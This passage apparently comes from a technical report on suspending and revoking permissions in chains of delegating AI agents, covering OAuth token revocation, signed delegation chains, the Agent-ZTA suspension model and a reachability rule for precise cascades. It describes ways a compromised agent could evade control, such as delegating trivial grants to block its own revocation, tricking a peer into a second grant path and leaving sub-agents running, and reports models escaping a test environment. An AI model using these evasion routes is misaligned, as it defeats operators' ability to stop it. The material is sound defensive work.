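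Suppose the finance department wants to withdraw P's permission to read invoices, and P has passed that permission to R. Under `RESTRICT`, the command fails and both keep the permission. The administrator learns that someone depends on P and can investigate, arrange another grant for R, or repeat the command with `CASCADE`. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, applies `RESTRICT` unless the administrator specifies `CASCADE`.

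In *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997) proposed another option, revocation that does not cascade, much like the local revocations described earlier. If P has been giving permissions to accomplices, the accomplices keep all of them after this kind of revocation.

### What revoking an OAuth token can leave behind

Most agents today hold OAuth tokens, and OAuth's standard method of revocation was not built for chains of agents. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013, RFC 7009) defines the method. It was meant for cases where a user logs out of a service or uninstalls an application, and the application then tells the authorization server that it no longer needs its token.

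The standard does include a small cascade. If an application revokes a refresh token, a server that supports revoking access tokens should also invalidate all access tokens based on the same authorization grant. If the application revokes an access token, the server may also revoke the refresh token. Beyond this, each server follows its own policy. Connect2id's *OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint* describes a server that invalidates all tokens issued to the same application for the same user. According to Resend's *Revoke Token*, revoking a refresh token ends the whole grant, and access tokens can't be revoked on their own.

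Sub-agents can fall outside all of these policies. Suppose R is registered as a separate application and got its token by exchanging P's. When the operator revokes P's refresh token, the server invalidates P's tokens, but R's token belongs to a different application and perhaps a different grant. The IETF standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* leaves it to each deployment whether revoking the original token affects the new one. P cannot get the server to revoke R's token, because the server accepts such a request only from the application that received the token.

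A token may keep working after the server has revoked it. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that some access tokens contain everything a gateway needs to check them, so the gateway never contacts the authorization server. Stopping such a token immediately requires extra communication between the gateway and the server, which the standard does not define. An operator may therefore revoke P's token and receive a success message while R keeps running and P continues for a while.

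### Chains of signed grants for agents

Several recent proposals give agents' credentials the tree structure that OAuth lacks. *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026), an individual draft submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, uses a signed record for each delegation. Every record except the first names exactly one parent, so the records form a tree. An agent can appear in the tree more than once, as R does in the invoice example, with one record under P and another under Q.

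Before allowing an action, the gateway checks every record on the chain from the root to the acting agent. If the check shows that any record has been revoked, the whole chain is invalid. The operator can therefore cut off a subtree by revoking the record at its top, without knowing which agents are in it. If the gateway cannot check whether a record has been revoked, it must not treat that record as active.

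Suppose the root revokes its grant to P, and R had issued Z's permission under the record it received from P. The result would be:

| Grant | After the root revokes P |
|---|---|
| Root to P | Revoked |
| P to R | Invalid |
| P to Y | Invalid |
| R to Z | Invalid |
| Root to Q | Valid |
| Q to R | Valid |

P and Y lose everything. R can still read invoices, but only through Q's grant. Z loses its only access and needs a new grant from R, even though R is still entitled to read the invoices that Z was archiving. A cruder tree that allowed each agent only one parent would have to place R under either P or Q. If it placed R under P, the cascade would also remove Q's grant to R. Liu and colleagues measured how often tree cascades remove access this way.

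An optional part of the draft also prevents R from switching chains unnoticed. If R was using its permission from P when the root revoked that permission, the gateway may accept Q's chain instead only if someone has authorized the switch and the system reports it. Without this rule, an operator might revoke a grant and see no change in what the agent does. Pidlisnyi does not define what counts as authorization for a switch.

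*Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026) describes a different way to produce the same cascade. Each token carries a list of its ancestors, and the issuer keeps a database of tokens. To revoke a token, the issuer finds every token that lists it as an ancestor and marks those as revoked too. The gateway then looks up only the token it receives.

This makes each check quicker, but it works only if the list is complete. If P creates a new token for a helper while the cascade is running, the search may miss it. Yakung recommends performing the cascade as a single database transaction and requires systems to treat revoked tokens as invalid. However, the draft's listed checks on a parent token at delegation cover its signature and expiry but not revocation. An issuer that performed only those checks could give a revoked agent a new child token, which the gateway would accept.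 Checking the whole chain at each use, as in Pidlisnyi's design, closes this gap.

Neither design revokes every credential. Pidlisnyi points out that the rule cannot apply to an ordinary token, which has no chain to check, so its issuer must revoke it separately. If Y exchanged its signed permission for a bank's API key, that key would still work after the cascade. There is also little evidence that the rule works in practice. Two published software packages implement it, but Pidlisnyi reports that no test in the related suites would fail if a system relied on listing descendants instead.

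### Cascades set off by mistake or by an attacker

The main objection to cascading is that one mistaken command can stop many agents that have done nothing wrong. For this reason, Ratify, another system of signed delegations, has no command that revokes everything a person has issued, so an operator who wants to do that must revoke each certificate separately. Its documentation, *Revocation*, gives the example of a typing slip that stops 10,000 customer agents.

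This protects someone who has issued 10,000 certificates directly, but it does much less for someone who has issued one certificate to a planning agent that then delegated to 10,000 other agents. Ratify checks every link in a chain, so revoking that one certificate stops the planning agent and every agent it delegated to.

The damage can grow quickly with depth. If each agent delegates to *b* others and the chains run *d* steps below the revoked agent, the cascade stops 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ agents. With three delegates per agent, it stops 13 agents at a depth of two, 121 at a depth of four and 88,573 at a depth of ten. Real systems are not this regular, but a mistake near the root will usually do far more damage than one near the end of a chain.

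An attacker could use the same mechanism to shut down a company's agents. AEGIS describes its kill switch, which halts an agent and revokes its delegations, as an attractive target. It requires authorization for every use and recommends confirmation from a senior person. However, AEGIS also states that nothing may delay the switch, and waiting for that person could delay it in a real emergency.

Limiting who can revoke a grant contains the danger better. In Pidlisnyi's revocation format, only the issuer of a delegation can revoke it directly. An attacker who controls P could stop R and Y from using what P gave them, but could not affect Q. The attacker would need the root's key to stop everyone, and could do worse things with that key than revoke permissions.

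A mistaken cascade is also hard to repair because these designs make revocation permanent, so it is more important to catch the mistake beforehand. Pidlisnyi allows an authorized party to record that a revocation was an error, but the record does not restore any permission. AEGIS likewise forbids reinstating a revoked permission, so that each new period of access requires a new authorization.

One precaution is to limit the depth of delegation. Yakung allows ten delegations below the first token, and Pidlisnyi lets the issuer set a number that must fall by at least one at each step. A limit of ten does little if each agent has several delegates, as the figures above show, and no depth limit helps when one agent delegates directly to thousands. Karp warns that strict limits also tempt users to share credentials.

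A preview of what the cascade would remove is more useful. *ruvix-cap*, a software library for managing capabilities, has a function that collects every capability a revocation would remove, so that an operator can inspect the list first. An issuer with Yakung's database could run the same search before revoking anything. An operator who expected to stop three agents and saw 10,000 on the list would probably notice the error.

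Previews work less well for chains that agents can extend without contacting a central server, because no one may have a full list of the descendants. Pidlisnyi notes that a record of the descendants processed in a completed cascade does not prove that there were no others. A preview can therefore underestimate the damage, and it can be out of date by the time the operator confirms the command.

`RESTRICT` protects more firmly against mistakes, because the system won't revoke a grant while any known grant depends on it. But if P were hostile and knew that the root used `RESTRICT`, it could block its own revocation by delegating a trivial permission to a helper. Each time an administrator removed the helper's grant, P could make another. `RESTRICT` is therefore a sensible default for routine changes, such as replacing P with a newer version, but an operator who suspects that an attacker controls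 P needs to be able to override it with `CASCADE`.

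## The case for suspending first

When P makes a strange payment, the operator usually can't tell at first whether an attacker controls P or P has misread an invoice. Supporters of suspending first say the operator should suspend P immediately and find out what happened before deciding whether to resume or revoke it. The gateway refuses a suspended agent's requests just as it refuses a revoked agent's, so the operator gives up little protection in the meantime. If the alarm was false, P can resume with its existing grants, and nobody has to approve them again.

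### Acting on an alarm that may be false

Real attacks are rare, so most security alarms are false. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. Suppose that operation added a second check that was right 99% of the time for both real attacks and false alarms. Out of a million alerts, 100 would be real. The check would forward 99 of those to an operator, along with 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of the alarms the operator saw would be real. The one-in-10,000 figure comes from ordinary security alerts in one organisation, and alarms about agents may be more or less reliable.

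Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real. Let *S* be what the company saves by having only suspended the agent if the alarm is false, and *L* the extra loss from having only suspended it if the alarm is real. Suspending is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × *S* > *p* × *L*

If *p* is 1%, suspending first is better unless *L* is more than 99 times *S*. If *p* is 90%, revoking is better once *L* exceeds a ninth of *S*. *L* is above zero because someone may lift the suspension too early, or a thief may wait for it to end.

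*A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes a false alarm in November 2026, when Google's automated defences against hijacking disabled a developer's account while he was verifying his identity to use a coding agent. Google called this a mistake and restored the account within a day. The account belonged to a person, but a company that stops agents automatically will make the same kind of error.

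Suspension can still do harm. Sharma also reports a developer's complaint that his Google payments account froze when he tried to buy fried chicken, and that the freeze stopped his advertising income and YouTube earnings. Because suspension seems to do little harm, designers may let automated systems use it on weak evidence. Lifting it may not repair the damage. Google Cloud wrongly suspended the hosting company Railway in May 2026. Khanduri and De Arkland write in Railway's incident report that access came back ten minutes after Railway identified the cause, but according to InfoQ (2026), core networking took another three hours.

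Suspending first also preserves evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends four states for an agent's identity (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that nobody confuses withdrawing access with deleting the agent, and the audit records survive. This is mainly an argument against deletion, since a system can revoke a permission and keep its logs. But suspension also leaves the delegation graph as it was when the alarm went off, so an investigator can see that Z depended on R and R on P, whereas a cascade like System R's deletes those grants.

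### Delegated and usable authority in Agent-ZTA

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, turn suspension into a rule that a system applies to every request. The last three letters stand for "zero trust architecture", an approach to security in which being inside a company's network is not enough to earn a program's requests any trust. Their model, published in November 2026, keeps two sets of operations for each agent. *D* is the delegated authority, the most that the agent's chain of grants allows. *E*(*t*) is the authority the agent can use at time *t*. The basic constraint is

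*E*(*t*) ⊆ *D*

which means that every operation in *E*(*t*) is also in *D*. *D* itself can't exceed any grant on the chain. The root lets P read, edit and delete invoices, but P lets R only read them, so R's *D* through P covers only reading. A security event can shrink *E*(*t*), even to nothing, without changing *D*. When the agent's condition improves, *E*(*t*) can grow again, but never beyond *D*.

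An agent with two chains, like R, has a separate *D* and *E*(*t*) for each. Every request relies on one chain, and R can't switch to the other just to evade a restriction.

Suppose Z asks to read a paid invoice through the chain from the root to P, R and Z. The decision takes six steps:

1. The gateway intercepts the request, and a separate decision component verifies Z's identity and the chain behind the request.
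2. The decision component checks that reading paid invoices is within Z's *D*, and refuses the request if it isn't.
3. It looks up which agents higher in the chain matter for this operation. A company might decide that P's condition matters for payments but not for reading.
4. It collects the latest accepted security reports on Z, on those agents and on this branch of the work. If a required report is missing, out of date or unverifiable, it refuses the request.
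5. It applies the restrictions that follow from the reports, and all of them must permit the operation.
6. The gateway carries out the operation only if the answer is yes. Z's next request starts again at step 1.

No language model takes part in this decision, so an instruction hidden in an invoice can't talk the decision component into a different answer.

The rule in step 4 treats a missing report as a reason to refuse requests. If the monitoring service that reports on P goes down, Z's requests fail wherever P's condition matters, even though nobody has accused P of anything. Khan and Syed acknowledge that this can reduce availability. An attacker who could block the reports could also use the rule to stop a company's agents. But the rule is much easier to accept when the refusal is temporary, because Z's next request can succeed under its existing grant once a fresh report arrives. A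 system that revoked permissions whenever a report was late would often have to reissue them unnecessarily.

A security event can affect agents both above and below it in a chain. If P is compromised, the company's policy can restrict R and Z, even though their credentials are still valid. If R reads an invoice containing planted instructions, the policy can restrict Z below it and mark P's work on that branch for reassessment. This doesn't treat P as compromised everywhere, so P's unrelated tasks can continue.

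Delegation graphs show who gave permissions to whom, but information can take other routes. In the invoice example, if R passes a false amount up to P, P may tell Y to pay it. Y is neither above nor below R in the graph, so the event at R restricts Y only if policy treats the payment as part of P's affected work.

A branch can be in one of three modes. In normal mode, the security event record adds no restriction. Restricted mode allows only a set of operations chosen in advance. "Jail" mode allows even fewer. For example, an agent may be able to read approved diagnostic material but not write, publish to the network or delegate. An operator can therefore keep an agent available for questioning while blocking most of the actions that could cause damage. Jail mode only limits permissions, so isolating the agent's program from other systems requires a separate sandbox.

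Khan and Syed work through the rule for a chain in which a user delegates to A, A to B, and B to C. C may read and write a resource, and the policy counts A's condition for writing but not for reading:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| All agents are normal | C can read and write |
| A's security has degraded | C can only read |
| The report on A is missing or too old | C can't write |
| C takes in untrusted input and its branch enters jail mode | C can't write on that branch, and other branches are unaffected |
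| An agent outside the chain has degraded | No new restriction on C |

Khan and Syed also state five properties of the model, including that no security report can give an agent more than *D*, and that an event on one branch doesn't affect unrelated branches. These properties follow from the definitions if the records are trustworthy and agents can't bypass the gateway. They offer no measurements of attacks stopped, delays or mistaken refusals. They leave it to others to compare the model with a well-configured existing system, and they assume another tool detects the compromise.

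### Lifting a suspension that has spread

A system can stop every agent below P by computing each agent's status when that agent makes a request, or by writing the suspension into each agent's record. The two methods look the same while the suspension lasts but differ when someone lifts it.

Suppose that R issued Z's grant under the permission it had from P, and that the root suspends its grant to P at 10:00. If the gateway checks the whole chain at each request, the system has to mark only that grant as suspended. The gateway then finds the mark and refuses every request from P, Y or Z, and any that R makes through P. R can still read invoices through Q. When the root removes the mark, the affected grants work again from the next request.

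If the system instead writes "suspended" into each record, it has to change four entries: root to P, P to R, P to Y, and R to Z. Lifting the suspension means finding and changing all four again. If an operator clears only P's entry, Y still can't pay bills, even though the reason for suspending it is gone.

A second incident makes this harder. At 10:30, an investigator notices that Z has been copying invoices to the wrong archive and suspends R's grant to Z. That entry is already marked "suspended", so nothing changes. At noon the investigator clears P, and the system sets all four entries back to active, so Z resumes copying invoices to the wrong archive.

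To prevent this, each entry has to record every reason for its suspension. A grant becomes usable again only when no reasons are left:

| Grant | Reasons at 10:30 | Reasons after P is cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Root to P | P's payment | None |
| P to R | P's payment | None |
| P to Y | P's payment | None |
| R to Z | P's payment; Z's copying | Z's copying |

The computed method handles this correctly without extra bookkeeping, because Z's grant and P's grant are marked separately. As with revocation, checking the whole chain takes longer but also covers any helper that Y creates in the meantime.

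*Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) describes a complication with negative authorizations. Withdrawing one reactivates the grants further down, but any scheme other than the weak global one may also have added replacement grants, which the operator must delete too. For example, the root might suspend P but give R and Y temporary grants so that they can keep working. If those grants remained after P was reinstated, R and Y would keep their access even if the root later revoked P. Cramer and colleagues suggest labelling each replacement with the suspension it belongs to, so that the system can remove both together.

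Microsoft's Entra ID shows how suspension differs from revocation in practice. Companies create agent identities in Entra from a blueprint, a shared parent record. The blueprint is a template and doesn't delegate its own permissions, but restoring what lies below it poses the same problem. Rencore, a software company, describes disabling the blueprint's main identity as a kill switch, because it stops Entra from issuing tokens to any agent made from that blueprint. Microsoft notes that disabling leaves all the agents' records in place.

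Deleting the blueprint, by contrast, starts a background task that deletes each agent's record, sometimes hours or days later. An administrator can restore deleted records within 30 days. But if the task has already run, restoring the blueprint does not bring back its agents, so the administrator must restore each one individually.

### Chen and Su's revocation request

Chen and Su (2026) propose a way to withdraw permissions from an agent and its delegates with one request. Their draft, *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation*, is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force dated 27 April 2026. They criticise the existing OAuth method for handling only single tokens, leaving sub-agents' tokens valid, and offering no way to suspend permissions.

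The revocation request names an agent and gives a reason and a cascade depth. A depth of 0 affects only that agent, and −1 means no limit. The revocation is permanent unless the optional field `revoke_for_duration` makes it a suspension for a set number of seconds. The sender can also list particular permissions to remove or keep. The server replies with a transaction number, the agents it stopped, the number of tokens it revoked and any failures, whereas ordinary OAuth returns only a success message.

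Suppose the operator suspends P for two hours with unlimited depth, and the server stops P, R, Y and Z. Chen and Su do not say what happens to R, Y and Z when the two hours are up. They might all resume with P, or P might return alone and have to delegate again. Two companies could both follow the draft and get different results from the same request.

The draft also doesn't define a request to resume an agent, so if the investigator clears P after 20 minutes, the operator has no standard way to end the suspension early. Chen and Su also don't explain how a second suspension would combine with the first. Their sample error message covers an agent that "has already been revoked", so a server that treated suspended agents as revoked might reject the later request to stop Z for copying invoices, and Z would then resume along with P.

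Modest additions to the draft could fix most of this. A server could keep one record of the suspension at P, with its depth and end time, and compute the status of R, Y and Z from that. Alternatively, it could write to each agent's record and label every entry with the transaction number it already returns. A resume request naming that number would then lift only that suspension. The draft's security considerations section, where one would expect rules about who may suspend or resume agents, still reads "TBD".

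### Forgotten grants, early returns and stolen keys

Critics of suspension object that suspended grants pile up. Least privilege calls for an agent to lose a permission when its task ends, but a suspended grant stays on record until someone decides what to do with it. Many companies are bad at making such decisions. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) describes an analysis by the security company Arrakis of thousands of its customers' agents. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days and still had their credentials. Some may run only once a quarter, but 44% had not run in 180 days. Arrakis's chief executive blames the fact that in most companies nobody is responsible for an agent that falls out of use.

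The dormant agents were still enabled, so their permissions worked, and outsiders could start about a quarter of them through an unsigned web request. Suspending them would have made them safer. The danger comes when someone lifts a suspension, because that also restores permissions the agent no longer needs.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested what happens when a coding agent keeps a permission after finishing the subtask that required it. A system that never withdrew permissions allowed all ten attempts to reuse a leftover permission, while a system that withdrew them at the end of each subtask refused all ten. Ten attempts in a controlled setting is a small sample, but the result supports checking what an agent still needs before resuming it. A company could also set a deadline for an operator to resume or revoke each suspended grant.

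Someone must also be able to lift suspensions, and an attacker may target that person. Revocation has the same problem because someone must be able to issue new grants. But lifting one suspension can restore dozens of grants at once, including some that the person has never seen. More people may also hold this power than an operator expects. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that a company can shut off Security Copilot, a Microsoft security assistant, by deleting the computing capacity it runs on. Holders of eight administrative roles, including billing administrators, can then turn it back on by buying more capacity. A company that suspends an agent over a security incident should require approval from someone who knows the incident before the suspension is lifted, and no agent should be able to lift its own suspension.

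The opposite problem is getting anyone to restore access. Sharma points out that the developer whose Google account was disabled had a viral post and could reach someone at Google DeepMind directly, while most people have only an appeal form. An agent's owner in a large company may also struggle to find anyone willing to take responsibility for switching the agent back on.

A time limit solves that problem, but it can restore an agent's permissions before anyone has investigated. If an operator suspends P for 12 hours on a Friday evening and nobody investigates, P will be paying bills again on Saturday morning. After a security incident, it is safer to continue the suspension until someone reviews it. Automatic resumption makes more sense for a minor fault, such as an agent sending too many requests, where a forgotten suspension would do more harm than an early return.

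A stolen key is the hardest case for suspension. If a thief has copied Y's key, suspending Y's permission stops both Y and the thief, and lifting the suspension lets both continue. Waiting doesn't help, because stolen keys can work for years. SC Media's *Gemini hacked three companies* cites a finding by the security firm GitGuardian that 64% of the leaked secrets it confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

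The operator therefore has to replace Y's key before lifting the suspension. If the system stores the grant separately from the key, Y can keep the grant, so suspension still saves some work. But in a signed chain, if the thief has P's signing key, P's signature no longer proves that P made the grants to R and Y, so P must sign them again with a new key. Suspension then gives the operator time to prepare, but the grants still have to be reissued.

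### How companies stop agents in practice

Companies that retire agents often combine suspension with revocation. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology services company Concentrix advises deactivating an agent without fully removing it. He would archive its prompts, background material and safety rules so the company can bring it back quickly if deactivating it causes trouble. Other specialists in the article recommend disabling the agent's keys and access tokens for outside services. A company that does both keeps the agent's design, but the agent may need new credentials if it returns.

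Microsoft recommends disabling agents when a company wants to stop them temporarily, investigate a problem or retire them gradually. An administrator can disable one agent, a whole blueprint, or every agent identity in the company, which Microsoft calls a "temporary, reversible, tenant-wide hold". It advises administrators to run the policies for such a hold in a reporting mode first, to see what they would block. An operator facing an attack has no time for this trial run, so it has to happen beforehand. Microsoft also warns that blocking agent identities may push teams to run agents under ordinary application accounts, where they are harder to recognise.

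Banks have been reviewing their controls since July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and elsewhere. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that several large and mid-sized American banks are limiting how long their agents can run and preventing them from accessing passwords and activity records. The fuller text in Hindustan Times, *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, adds that banks are reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a faulty or compromised agent and identify any processes it had created. Reuters attributes this to four unnamed sources and doesn't say whether a disconnected agent would keep its permissions.

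Finding the processes an agent created matters because stopping the agent may not stop them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sub-agents that keep running, unseen and unsupervised, after someone terminates the agent that launched them, and recommends passing the interruption down to them. A bank that suspended a loan-processing agent but missed its sub-agents would stop only part of the work.

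One of Reuters' sources said that banks are also testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, in case they have to shut down the agents that do this work. A backup gives investigators the time they need to find out what went wrong. Without one, suspending a fraud-detection agent leaves transactions unchecked, and managers will press for its return before anyone knows the cause.

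## The case for revoking only what depended on the withdrawn grant

A company that revokes a grant must also decide which other agents lose access. In the invoice example, planner P and auditor Q have each given R permission to read invoices for them. If P ends its grant, there is a good case for letting R keep the access Q granted. The audit still has to be done, Q's own permission is still valid, and nobody with authority over Q's grant has withdrawn it.

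Supporters of precise revocation want an agent to lose access only if that access depended on the withdrawn grant. They agree that a permission should end when its source is withdrawn, but if agents P and Q have both granted R the same permission, they want R to keep it until both grants are withdrawn. This also protects against sabotage. If P's revocation could end what Q gave, any agent able to delegate to R could disable R for everyone else by granting it a permission it already had and then revoking it.

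### The reachability rule

Liu and colleagues turned this idea into an exact rule for agents in August 2026. As before, reach(*G*) is the set of agents that have a path of grants from a root in the graph *G*. Let *e* be the withdrawn grant and *G* − *e* the graph without it. The agents that should lose access are

*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* − *e*)

where the minus sign between two sets means "in the first but not in the second". *T*(*e*) therefore contains every agent that had a path from a root before the withdrawal and has none after it.

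These are exactly the agents whose every path from a root used *e*. The proof has two halves:

- Suppose an agent *v* is in *T*(*e*). It has a path in *G* but none in *G* − *e*. Any path that avoided *e* would still exist in *G* − *e*, so every path to *v* must use *e*.
- Suppose instead that *v* has at least one path in *G* and that all its paths use *e*. Removing *e* breaks all of them, so *v* is in reach(*G*) but not in reach(*G* − *e*), which puts it in *T*(*e*).

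To find *T*(*e*), a program searches the graph from the roots twice, once with *e* and once without it. The work grows in proportion to the number of agents and grants. In the prototype, it took about two milliseconds for a graph of 2,000 agents.

If P withdraws its grant to R, the root can still reach R and Z through Q, so *T*(*e*) is empty. If the root withdraws its grant to P, the second search finds Q, R and Z but not P or Y. If P and Q both withdraw their grants to R, the search finds P, Q and Y but not R or Z. The table compares these results with those of a simple tree cascade, which stops the agent that received the withdrawn grant and every agent below it.

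| Withdrawn | Lose access under the reachability rule | Lose access under a tree cascade |
|---|---|---|
| P to R | None | R, Z |
| Root to P | P, Y | P, R, Y, Z |
| P to R and Q to R | R, Z | R, Z |

The reachability rule ignores when each grant was made. Z therefore keeps its access, which it lost under Griffiths and Wade's method because R had shared the permission before receiving it from Q. The rule also avoids the race that Cramer and Casini describe between P's grant to Q and the root's revocation of P, because Q has its own grant from the root whichever comes first. R and a helper also can't keep their access by granting it to each other, because those grants create no path from a root.

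This principle is much older than AI agents. Bertino and colleagues defined cascading revocation in databases as deleting a grant only if every chain of grants supporting it included the revoked one, though they required the grants in a chain to be in time order. Liu and colleagues present their contribution as a format for agent software, in which each revocation specifies a single grant and includes signed evidence of who should lose access.

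### Withdrawing several grants at once

The last row of the table can't be worked out by combining the results of single withdrawals. Withdrawing either P's or Q's grant alone stops nobody, because the other grant remains. A program that calculated both results from the original graph and combined them would leave R and Z working after both P and Q had withdrawn their permission.

The correct method for a set of withdrawn grants *W* is to remove all of them before searching again:

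*T*(*W*) = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* − *W*)

A program can also handle the requests one after another, as long as it updates the graph after each one. After it removes P's grant, removing Q's grant cuts off R and Z.

Liu and colleagues tested the shortcut on 39,991 sets of two to four grants leading to the same agent, drawn from 200 randomly generated graphs of 80 agents each. Adding the single results missed at least one agent in 21.25% of the sets, averaged over the graphs. It missed 0.24 agents on average and five at most. The rate depends on how the researchers generated the graphs. The error is most likely in an emergency, when an operator who distrusts an agent withdraws all of its grants at once.

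### How often simpler cascades go wrong

Liu and colleagues tested how simpler rules perform on agent software, using the 25 LangGraph combinations mentioned earlier. Seven were separate workflows and 18 were variations on customer support. Of the 25, 13 contained an agent with more than one parent, and eight had agents run by different operators that shared another agent. The researchers ran each combination 20 times, producing 500 traces, or records of the runs, and converted the calls between agents into 2,000 signed grants.

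The researchers then simulated withdrawals and compared two simpler rules with the exact one. The tree cascade tends to take access from agents that still have another path to it. A cascade confined to one operator's domain tends to revoke too little, because it misses agents that other operators run.

| | Tree cascade | Cascade within one operator's domain |
|---|---|---|
| Error measured | Over-revocation | Under-revocation |
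| Grants whose withdrawal causes the error, averaged over the 25 combinations | 46.9% | 61.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 29.3% to 64.8% | 45.6% to 76.7% |
| Exactly right, out of 1,960 withdrawals | 35.7% | 49.0% |

The last row counts every withdrawal equally, so workflows with many grants affect it more than they affect the averages above it.

Under-revocation can occur if, for example, an outside archiving firm runs Z. When P and Q both withdraw their grants to R, a cascade that covers only the company's own agents stops R but leaves Z with access. In the simulation, this kind of cascade missed at least one agent in all 880 withdrawals where an agent in another domain should have lost access. A gateway that checks the whole chain at every request would refuse Z anyway. The danger is greater where each operator keeps its own list of valid permissions and must be told about a revocation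 before it can act.

In 320 of the simulated withdrawals, the agent losing a grant had another parent. The exact rule preserved the agent's access in all 320 cases, while the tree cascade always removed it. This follows from the definitions, since a tree cascade always stops the receiver of the withdrawn grant and the exact rule never stops an agent with another path. Each workflow was repeated 20 times, so there were only 16 distinct cases. The results show that the software applies the rule correctly, but not how much difference the rule would make to a company.

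The comparison also understates what tree designs can do. Liu and colleagues treat Pidlisnyi's proposal as a tree cascade that stops R entirely. As shown earlier, that proposal can cut off only Z and let R keep what Q gave it, so the exact rule still has an advantage, but a smaller one.

Evidence from other people's software also supports this. The researchers extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 open-source LangGraph applications, and 31 of these contained a point with several parents. Only 18 had no loops and could be tested directly. In those 18, a tree cascade gave the wrong answer for 54.9% of the 102 arrows. But the arrows came from the programs' control flow, which shows where work can go next. A program may pass on work without passing on a permission, so the arrows are not necessarily delegations.

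None of this shows how often precise revocation would help in normal use. The averages come from hand-picked workflows and treat every grant as equally likely to be withdrawn. A company may mostly withdraw grants from agents at the end of a chain, where there is nothing to cascade to. If every planner starts its own helpers and shares none of them, the tree cascade and the exact rule always give the same result. Liu and colleagues leave collecting traces from production systems to later work.

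### Reattaching delegates to the revoker

In 1997, Bertino and colleagues proposed a non-cascading revocation that preserves more access than the reachability rule. They had in mind employees who change jobs, as in Cramer and Casini's example, and noted that a cascade would also stop application programs that relied on the deleted permissions.

Their method first rewrites the target's grants as if the revoker had made them. It then runs an ordinary cascade, which has little left to delete. Using the times from the earlier table, suppose P revokes its grant to R at time 50. R had relied on P's permission to give Z access at time 30, so the system records a grant from P to Z, also dated 30. R can still read invoices through Q, and Z can now read them through P.

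If the root revokes P in this way, the grants to R and Y move to the root and only P loses access, so Y can keep paying bills. Under the reachability rule, Y would have to stop because its only path went through P. Reattachment therefore suits a routine replacement of P.

The revoker can end up responsible for grants it never chose to make. P might not know that Z exists, yet the records would name P as the source of Z's access. Bertino and colleagues suggest either telling the revoker which grants it is about to take over or keeping a log of who originally made them. Signed grants are harder to reattach. A database can change the name in a record, but only P can produce P's signature, so P would have to sign a new grant to Z.

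### Approvals that are only valid together

The reachability rule assumes that one valid path is enough. Suppose the company instead requires both P and Q to approve before R can read anything. If P withdraws its approval, the path through Q remains, so the rule would let R continue with only one of the two approvals. Liu and colleagues state that policies requiring more than one approval need a different calculation. Agents may well need such policies. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) includes "group delegation" among its types of delegation, which requires a set number of approvers.

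A more general rule comes from Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. For each agent, the system lists every smallest set of roots whose approval would be enough. Suppose the finance, security and legal departments (F, S and L) are separate roots, and F withdraws its approval:

| Policy | Smallest sufficient sets | Set left after F withdraws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
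| Either F or S | {F}, {S} | {S} | Agent keeps access |
| Both F and S | {F, S} | None | Agent loses access |
| Any two of F, S and L | {F, S}, {F, L}, {S, L} | {S, L} | Agent keeps access |

The agent can keep its access if at least one complete set of roots remains and the grants connecting those roots to the agent are still valid. The reachability rule assumes the policy in the first row.

The lists can become long. If an agent needs approval from any five of ten departments, there are 252 smallest sets of approvals that suffice. For a simple threshold like this, a program could count the remaining approvals instead. The lists are useful for mixed policies, such as "legal and any two others". In either case, someone has to record the policy along with the grants.

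### A second path arranged by a distrusted agent

Suppose an attacker controls R and expects P to find out. R sends Q a plausible request for access to more invoices, and Q grants it. When P revokes its own grant, the reachability rule lets R keep reading invoices through Q's grant. The graph correctly records that Q's authority does not depend on P, but not that R tricked Q into granting access.

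If the operator suspects R, it should withdraw every grant to R, which also stops Z unless Z has another source. Liu and colleagues intend their rule to be used for ending a single delegation, and accept that revoking everything an agent holds is appropriate when, for example, someone has stolen its key. Calculating exactly which permissions depended on the withdrawn grants is still useful in that case, because it spares agents below R that have other sources.

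However, P may not have the authority to withdraw every grant to R. Even a strong revocation would leave Q's grant in place, so P would have to ask the root to act. The result would be different if P had also let Y read and share invoices, and R had obtained its second grant from Y. *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"* (Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum, 2019) sets out rules under which P could override Y's grant to R, because Y's only chain runs through P.

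Permissions that a suspect agent arranged for others are harder to find. If a hijacked P persuaded Q to give a new helper access, the helper keeps that access after P is revoked, even under a strong revocation aimed only at grants to P. The operator needs a record of who requested each grant, which a delegation graph does not normally contain. Until someone has checked those requests, suspending the doubtful grants is safer than assuming that every surviving path is sound.

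A shared agent, R, can cause trouble even when it is honest. It may use Q's permission to finish a job it got from P, such as collecting invoices for an outside address. Zhu and Wang therefore require the system to record which approval each piece of work relies on, and to authorize any switch to another approval.

### A surviving path with narrower rights

An agent that still has a path after a revocation may have fewer rights than before. Suppose P let R read and edit invoices, while Q let R only read them. After P withdraws its grant, R should lose the right to edit. Liu and colleagues record the resource, action and limits of each grant, so a system can draw one graph for reading and another for editing. R would still have a path in the reading graph but none in the editing graph.

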